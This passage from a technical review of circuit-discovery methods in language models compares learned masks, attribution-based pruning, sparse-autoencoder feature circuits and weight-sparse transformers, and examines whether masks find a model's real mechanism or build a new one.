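Haider and colleagues therefore tried pruning edges after nodes. The second stage raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1% on IOI and from 95.2% to 98.8% on pronouns. KL divergence hardly changed. Accuracy on IOI fell from 98.4% to 96.1%, while accuracy on pronouns rose from 93.4% to 97.6%. On IOI, the edge stage needed only 1.3 GB more memory than node pruning, because few components were left to connect. (The node circuits in this test are not the ones in the main results, and the IOI circuit has a much higher logit difference, 7.9 against 5.0.)

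Pruning nodes first makes edge masks computationally feasible, but edge masks can't restore a component that the first stage removed. If the missing S-inhibition heads matter, the final circuit will be incomplete.

### Attribution first, then masks

A first stage can also use gradients. In 2023 Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the subnetwork selected by EAP could identify relevant edges better, and they recommended that order for future work. Gu and colleagues follow it in hybrid attribution and pruning (HAP), which runs EAP first and then Edge Pruning on the subnetwork EAP selects.

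HAP rescales the EAP scores to between −1 and 1 and uses them as the starting locations of the gates. With the usual constants, a gate at −1 is still non-zero in about 65% of samples and a gate at 1 in 93%, so the scores give each edge only a slight advantage or disadvantage, which training can reverse.

HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning on IOI, so it ran about 1.85 times as fast, though Gu and colleagues describe it as 46% faster. They kept Edge Pruning's training settings and don't explain which part of the work became faster. HAP's agreement with the hand-found circuit was 0.759, between EAP's 0.698 and Edge Pruning's 0.772.

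The first pass can discard edges that the circuit needs, and the second can't recover them. On the OR gate, for example, HAP would remove both inputs before mask training began. Gu and colleagues used a permissive threshold to guard against such losses but didn't tune it, and researchers working with larger models are tempted to set a stricter one because it saves more computation. The version of Edge Pruning that Mondorf and colleagues entered in the MIB competition also starts from attribution scores, but it is safer because it removes no edges in advance, so training can reopen an edge that scored badly.

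### Masks over learned features

A single neuron or head often takes part in several unrelated computations, so even a circuit with few of them can be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Latents correspond to single concepts, such as "this word has appeared before", more often than neurons do, which makes circuits built from them easier to read. However, earlier work placed an SAE at three points in every layer. A model with 80 layers would need 240 SAEs, which together can have more parameters than the model itself.

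*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training programme, uses only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart on the residual stream. Everything that later layers can use passes through the residual stream, so four SAEs are enough to show which information the model needs for a task.

The researchers trained a mask over the latents with continuous sparsification. Their prompts followed fixed templates, so each position could have its own gates. A closed gate replaced a latent with its average at that position. Training pushed the circuit's logit difference towards the full model's.

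The mask needed fewer latents than integrated gradients for the same performance on IOI, subject–verb agreement and predicting the output of Python code. One circuit recovered 95% of the model's logit difference with fewer than 20 latents. The gap was largest on Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary, where the model should predict an error message if the name isn't there. Integrated gradients recovered less than half of the performance on that task. The two methods were much closer on subject–verb agreement.

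SAEs reproduce activations imperfectly, and earlier methods added the remainder back as an "error node". This makes circuit size misleading, because a worse SAE leaves more information in the error node and the circuit then appears to need fewer latents. With only four SAEs, the errors accumulate less, and the researchers could leave out the error nodes.

The researchers also tested whether the full model uses the 55 latents in the agreement circuit. When they removed five random sets of 14 latents from both the circuit and the full model, the two mostly lost similar amounts of performance. Removing the whole circuit reduced the full model to chance. But integrated gradients did slightly better in some of these removal tests. The researchers also trained ten masks with different sparsity penalties, and the latents in the smaller circuits nearly always appeared in the larger ones.

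The dictionary circuit relies on latents that detect repeated words. If the name in the query has appeared before, the model predicts a value, and otherwise it predicts an error. The researchers used this to write a prompt that the full model gets wrong. In the entry `18: "Ethan"`, the name is a value, not a key, so looking up "Ethan" should give an error. Gemma assigned 66% probability to the first digit of a number and 8% to the error message.

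The method shows what information the model needs at four depths, but not which component computed it or when. This makes IOI circuits large, because a name that the model reads at the start and outputs at the end needs a latent in each of the four SAEs, even if the model does nothing with it in between. Each name also needs its own latents.

### Models trained to be sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to be easier to interpret, rather than adding a dictionary to a finished model. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just a few channels, the coordinates of the residual stream.

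Each node in these circuits is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a read from or write to a residual channel, and each edge is one non-zero weight. The researchers wrote 20 tasks that each have two possible next tokens, and trained a mask over the nodes for each task. One task, for example, is to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark.

The masks use straight-through gates without noise, like those in *SafeSeek*. The loss is the error on the correct answer plus a penalty on the number of open gates. A closed node takes its average value over the pretraining data. After every step, the researchers clamp each gate's trainable number to between −1 and 1. Clamping probably prevents saturation, since at a temperature of 1 the sigmoid's derivative is still 0.20 at the ends of that range, so a closed gate can reopen within a few steps.

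After training, Gao and colleagues search for the number of nodes at which the loss is exactly 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits, because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated, though they say it's unclear whether this correction is principled. The reported loss is therefore for the circuit plus a small adjustment fitted to the task.

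The masks needed a lot of tuning. An automatic search tried 256 settings for each combination of model and task, which came to 5,120 training runs for one model on all 20 tasks. Results were generally poor at first and much better towards the end of the search, so a single run with default settings could have made the circuits look much larger than they are. The tuned masks found far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution did, at every target loss. The team also tried a method based on hard concrete gates but couldn't get it to beat their own.

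At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense ones. Part of this difference follows from counting non-zero weights as edges, because in a dense model nearly every kept neuron connects to every kept channel. But the sparse circuits are also small enough for people to understand completely. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

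1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

The components in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

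A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket. This happened in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment also made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets.

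Understanding each of the three circuits studied took one researcher about a day of work, including removing by hand some unnecessary nodes that the mask had kept. The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

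Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable models.

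They also train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP block. They can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one of its nodes and carry the change over to the dense model. In one test, a four-layer dense model was given a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and they altered the node that represents the type of quotation mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change had a weaker effect on another task, predicting whether a line of code ends in a colon.

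## 2024 to 2026: does a mask find the model's mechanism or build one

If a circuit from a learned mask matches the full model on new prompts, its parts are enough to produce the behaviour under the chosen ablation. The mask may have found a mechanism the intact model already uses, or gradient descent may have built a working path from parts that normally do something else. Haider and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and compare it to the strong lottery ticket, in which a mask gives a network with random weights an ability it lacked.

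These readings predict different results. If the mask found a mechanism, repeated runs should keep mostly the same parts, removing one of those parts from the intact model should hurt the behaviour, and training a mask on scrambled weights should fail. If the mask built one, repeated runs may keep different parts, the intact model may not need them, and a mask trained on scrambled weights may do almost as well. These tests are harder to interpret because models often have several ways of doing the same thing.

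### Repeated runs

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks. The sparsity targets were 97.5% for IOI, 99% for greater-than and 97% for pronouns. Sparsity and KL divergence were nearly the same across seeds, but the edges differed. Among the 66 pairs of circuits for each task, the intersection over union of the edges was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

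Two circuits of equal size with an intersection over union of 0.6 share 75% of their edges. Two random selections at 97.5% sparsity would score about 0.01, so the runs agree far more than chance. Still, about a quarter of each circuit, or 200 of roughly 800 edges on IOI, changes between seeds with hardly any effect on the KL divergence. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant, but they leave open how to define a circuit in a model with redundant parts.

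Five runs of node pruning with different seeds seem to have been more consistent, keeping largely the same heads on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B. Haider and colleagues conclude that their method consistently recovers the same circuits. But they tested this on one task in one model, and they published maps of the heads without reporting a number for the overlap. For neurons, they compared how many were kept in each layer, not which ones.

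Agreement is also easier to reach with large units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used attribution scores to extract a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, on six tasks and five language models. They measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of units that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. With heads and MLP blocks as units, the median share was 88.6% for EAP-IG, and with single MLP neurons it was 3.9%.

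The recurring heads and blocks were not specific to a task, though. Zeroing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than zeroing another task's set. The heads that survived all five node-pruning runs could therefore include many that the model needs for almost any task. Neuron circuits were far more specific. Circuits also differed more between methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an intersection over union of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

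### Substitutes and filler

Suppose heads A and B send the same signal to a later component that needs only one of them. A mask keeps one of them at random, as it does with the two inputs of the OR gate. A real model may contain hundreds of such pairs.

Suppose an IOI circuit has 800 edges, of which 400 are essential and the other 400 each have one equally good substitute elsewhere in the model. Two runs that choose at random between each of those edges and its substitute would share the 400 essential edges and about 200 of the others. They would contain about 1,000 different edges between them, so their intersection over union would be about 0.6, in the middle of the range that Bhaskar and colleagues found. The model would have $2^{400}$ equally faithful circuits of this size.

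A duller explanation fits the same number. Perhaps 600 edges are essential and the other 200 are filler, edges that make so little difference that each run picks them almost arbitrarily. Two runs then share 600 of 1,000 edges, which also gives 0.6. Combining all 12 circuits would distinguish the two cases:

| | 400 essential edges, 400 with a substitute | 600 essential edges, 200 filler |
|---|---|---|
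| Overlap of two circuits | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Edges in all 12 circuits | About 400 | About 600 |
| Those edges run on their own | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour survives |
| Edges in at least one circuit | About 1,200 | Nearly 3,000 |

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the edges that their instruction and few-shot circuits share in CodeLlama-13B, but not the edges shared by circuits from different seeds. That test would take little compute, since twelve runs on GPT-2 small take about nine hours on one graphics card. When Bayazit and colleagues combined three masks for removing facts from GPT-2, the weights common to all three hardly mattered, as one would expect if the masks were substitutes for one another.

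If substitutes explain the variation, each mask identifies a real but incomplete part of the model's mechanism. A and B both carry the signal in the intact model, and each mask leaves out one of them. Different circuits from different seeds are therefore not evidence that training the mask built a new mechanism.

### A path that the intact model never uses

Training a mask can also build a path through a component that plays no part in the model's answer, even with interchange ablation. Suppose component C outputs $a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two earlier heads. Both heads output 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", so C always outputs 0.

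A mask can keep the edge that carries $a$ and cut the one that carries $b$, with a "no" prompt as the corrupted version of each "yes" prompt and vice versa. On a "yes" prompt, C then receives $a=1$ and the corrupted value $b=-1$, and outputs 2. On a "no" prompt it outputs −2. C's output therefore gives the right answer on every prompt, new or old. If the model actually answers through a different path that also contributes 2 or −2 but has more edges, the KL divergence is zero for either path, so the sparsity penalty favours the one through C.

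*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about a related effect. Makelov and colleagues had warned that interventions on a model's activations can switch on a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Suppose one neuron is −1 on one input and 1 on another but doesn't affect any later component, while a second neuron is 0 on both inputs but does affect later components. If a researcher copies only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal $(1,1)$ from the second input to the first, the state moves from $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The output changes because the second neuron is now 1, although it was 0 on both inputs.

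Wu and colleagues replied that their method's explanations still predict the model's behaviour and let researchers control it, which may be all that some users need. Bhaskar and colleagues cite the same warning when discussing the limitations of Edge Pruning, since a circuit could match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

### Removing one edge at a time

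Bhaskar and colleagues checked how far this had happened in four of their circuits, with sparsities between 96.4% and 98.8%. For each edge $e$ in a circuit $C$ of the model $M$, they computed

$$m_e=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,M\setminus e),\qquad c_e=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C\setminus e).$$

Here $m_e$ is the damage from removing the edge from the full model, and $c_e$ is the circuit's divergence from the model after removing the same edge from the circuit. An edge with a large $c_e$ and an $m_e$ near zero is a warning sign. The edge from component C to the output in the invented path is an example. It carries 0 on both prompts in the full model, so removing it there changes nothing, but the circuit fails without it.

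On all four tasks, every circuit edge that was important to the model was also important to the circuit, and the two importance scores were almost linearly related. The exceptions were edges that the model didn't need at all but whose removal changed the circuit's divergence by a small, non-negligible amount. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the mask had discarded backup components, or that the full model can compensate for a missing part and the circuit can't. They advise researchers to check what they learn from a circuit on the full model.

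This is the best evidence that Edge Pruning's circuits are mostly found rather than built, because a circuit made largely of invented paths should contain many edges with a large $c_e$ and no effect on the model. But the check covers only edges inside the circuit, so it misses any important edge that the mask removed. It also can't distinguish a real path with a backup from an invented one. If the mask keeps head A and drops its substitute B, removing A breaks the circuit but doesn't affect the model, and the same is true of the path through C. Removing A and B together from the full model would distinguish the two cases, because the model needs one of them and never needs C. Circuits from other seeds would supply candidates for B.

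### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria could single out one explanation even with a perfect search. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit on its own, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

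They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates, and found 536 per circuit on average. There are many because a neuron's activations don't determine where "off" ends and "on" begins. For example, if a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are 1, a threshold at 0.3 makes it an OR gate and a threshold at 0.8 makes it an AND gate. Even if training produced the same mask every time, the circuit it selects could still be read as different combinations of gates.

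Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings per network from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models also perform many tasks with the same weights, which may somewhat reduce their number of readings. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could enumerate the circuits only in the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones.

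These counts don't carry over directly to learned masks. Each circuit was tested by running it on its own, which amounts to zero ablation, and it had to give the right answer but not match a distribution. An exhaustive search also counts a working circuit again for every harmless extra connection. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because being one node larger is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They think stricter criteria might help, such as requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out.

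### Statistical tests for a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of an ideal circuit into three tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the model about as often as the model outscores the circuit. They allow anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
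- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

The equivalence test depends only on whether the circuit or the model scores higher, so a circuit fails if it always does slightly better than the model. A mask trained to maximize the logit difference would probably fail for this reason. DiscoGP's completeness loss trains for something close to independence, so passing the independence test is less informative for DiscoGP than for other methods.

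Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two compiled transformers and four circuits that researchers had found by hand. The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit without making either less faithful. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data showed no violation, and they didn't study how often violations go undetected.

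They also compared the circuits with random subgraphs. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random subgraphs with 90% of the model's edges. If a model had only one circuit for a task, a random subgraph should match that circuit's faithfulness only as often as it contains the circuit. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit. A subgraph that does as well without containing the circuit must perform the task another way, so the comparison could also estimate how many interchangeable circuits a model has. None of the six circuits came from a learned mask, but the test would be useful for circuits that did.

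### Provable guarantees

Two papers from 2026 replace some of this testing with proofs. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives provable guarantees that a circuit is stable and leaves out unstable components. Its circuit for recognising African crocodiles in photographs kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped those that respond to birds. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than the baselines and up to 56% higher accuracy, and they stayed reliable on unfamiliar kinds of images where the baselines got worse.

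Dropping unstable parts makes sense if they are filler or spurious cues. But if heads A and B are interchangeable, a rule that drops whatever varies between equally good solutions would drop both, even though the model needs one of them.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a continuous region instead of testing samples. Its algorithms, tested on vision models, can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model throughout such a region, that they still agree across a continuous range of replacement values, and that the circuit is minimal in one of several senses.

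Agreement over a region of inputs is still only agreement between outputs, so an invented path could satisfy it. The guarantee about replacement values is more useful here. The path through C works only because the corrupted $b$ is −1 when $a$ is 1. If the replacement for $b$ could be anything from −1 to 1, C's output would range from 2 down to 0, and the circuit would no longer match the model.

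### What the usual safeguards rule out

Haider and colleagues defend interchange ablation as a safeguard. They argue that a corrupted prompt pushes the model away from the right answer, so only components that distinguish right from wrong answers can survive. This rules out one way a mask can build a path, but component C survives even though it does not distinguish right from wrong answers in the intact model.

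Interchange ablation also distorts tests that remove a circuit and measure the damage. Shi and colleagues found that on the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. This is probably because replacing every edge gives the model's ordinary output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only some edges mixes activations from two prompts and can give an output unlike either prompt's. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it, particularly with interchange ablation.

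DiscoGP's loss does not match the model's output distribution. A loss that does probably helps most on prompts where the model is uncertain or wrong, because a path created by the mask is less likely to reproduce the model's mistakes. Such a loss still constrains only the output, so the masked network could match it through a path the full model doesn't use.

Testing on held-out prompts rules out memorisation, which is possible because a mask can hold more information than the training answers contain. Choosing 800 edges in GPT-2 small takes about 5,400 bits, while the answers to Edge Pruning's 200 IOI training prompts take one bit each. Edge Pruning's circuits also worked on new prompts, so they didn't simply store the answers, but the path through C would pass this test too.

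Controls with random or scrambled weights measure how much a mask can build when the network has no learned mechanism to find. Neither Bhaskar and colleagues nor Haider and colleagues report such a control for their methods, even though subnetwork probing had made some progress on a scrambled network in the 2023 comparison with ACDC. The control would be worth running, but a poor score on random weights wouldn't show that a mask built nothing in the trained model, because a trained network contains many more useful parts than a random one.

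Comparing masks trained from different random seeds reveals parts that can replace one another and parts the circuit doesn't need. It can miss a path that the mask created and the full model doesn't use, because every run may keep that path if it best satisfies the training objective. The most direct test is still to remove the circuit's parts from the full model, individually and in groups.

### Several mechanisms in one dataset

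All of this assumes that the model has one mechanism for the prompts in the dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They mixed prompts from two different tasks in equal parts and looked for a single circuit with 5% of the model's edges. One pair of tasks was addition and entity binding, in which a prompt says which object is in which box and the model has to name the contents of one box. On Llama-3.1-8B, with EAP-IG and a faithfulness score on which 1 matches the full model, the results were:

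| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit was useless on the other task's prompts, yet the circuit from the mixture did as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Among the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 2% were in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's faithfulness would have no reason to suspect that it contained two mechanisms.

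The same thing can happen within what researchers call one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested 136 pairs of variants on three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, which may mean that one mechanism contains the other. In seven, neither did. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth.

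Edge overlap poorly predicted whether circuits were interchangeable. The median intersection over union was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. Different seeds of Edge Pruning on a single dataset produce overlaps of 0.5 to 0.7, so a similar overlap between masks for two datasets is little evidence of whether the model processes the datasets differently.

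Rai and colleagues used attribution methods and exact patching, not learned masks, but a task-wide mask should have the same problem, because training minimises the average loss over all prompts. The mask can also drop a rare mechanism. Suppose a mechanism has 40 edges, each edge kept adds 0.01 to the loss, and losing the mechanism raises the KL divergence by 2 on the prompts that use it. If half the prompts use it, dropping it adds 1 to the average divergence and removes only 0.4 of edge penalty, so training should keep it. If a tenth of them do, dropping it adds only 0.2, so the total loss is lower without it, and the average divergence would still look good.

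Their remedy is to compute EAP-IG scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism, and check whether the resulting circuits work on different prompts. The same clustering could precede mask training, but it would require one run per cluster, with fewer training prompts in each.
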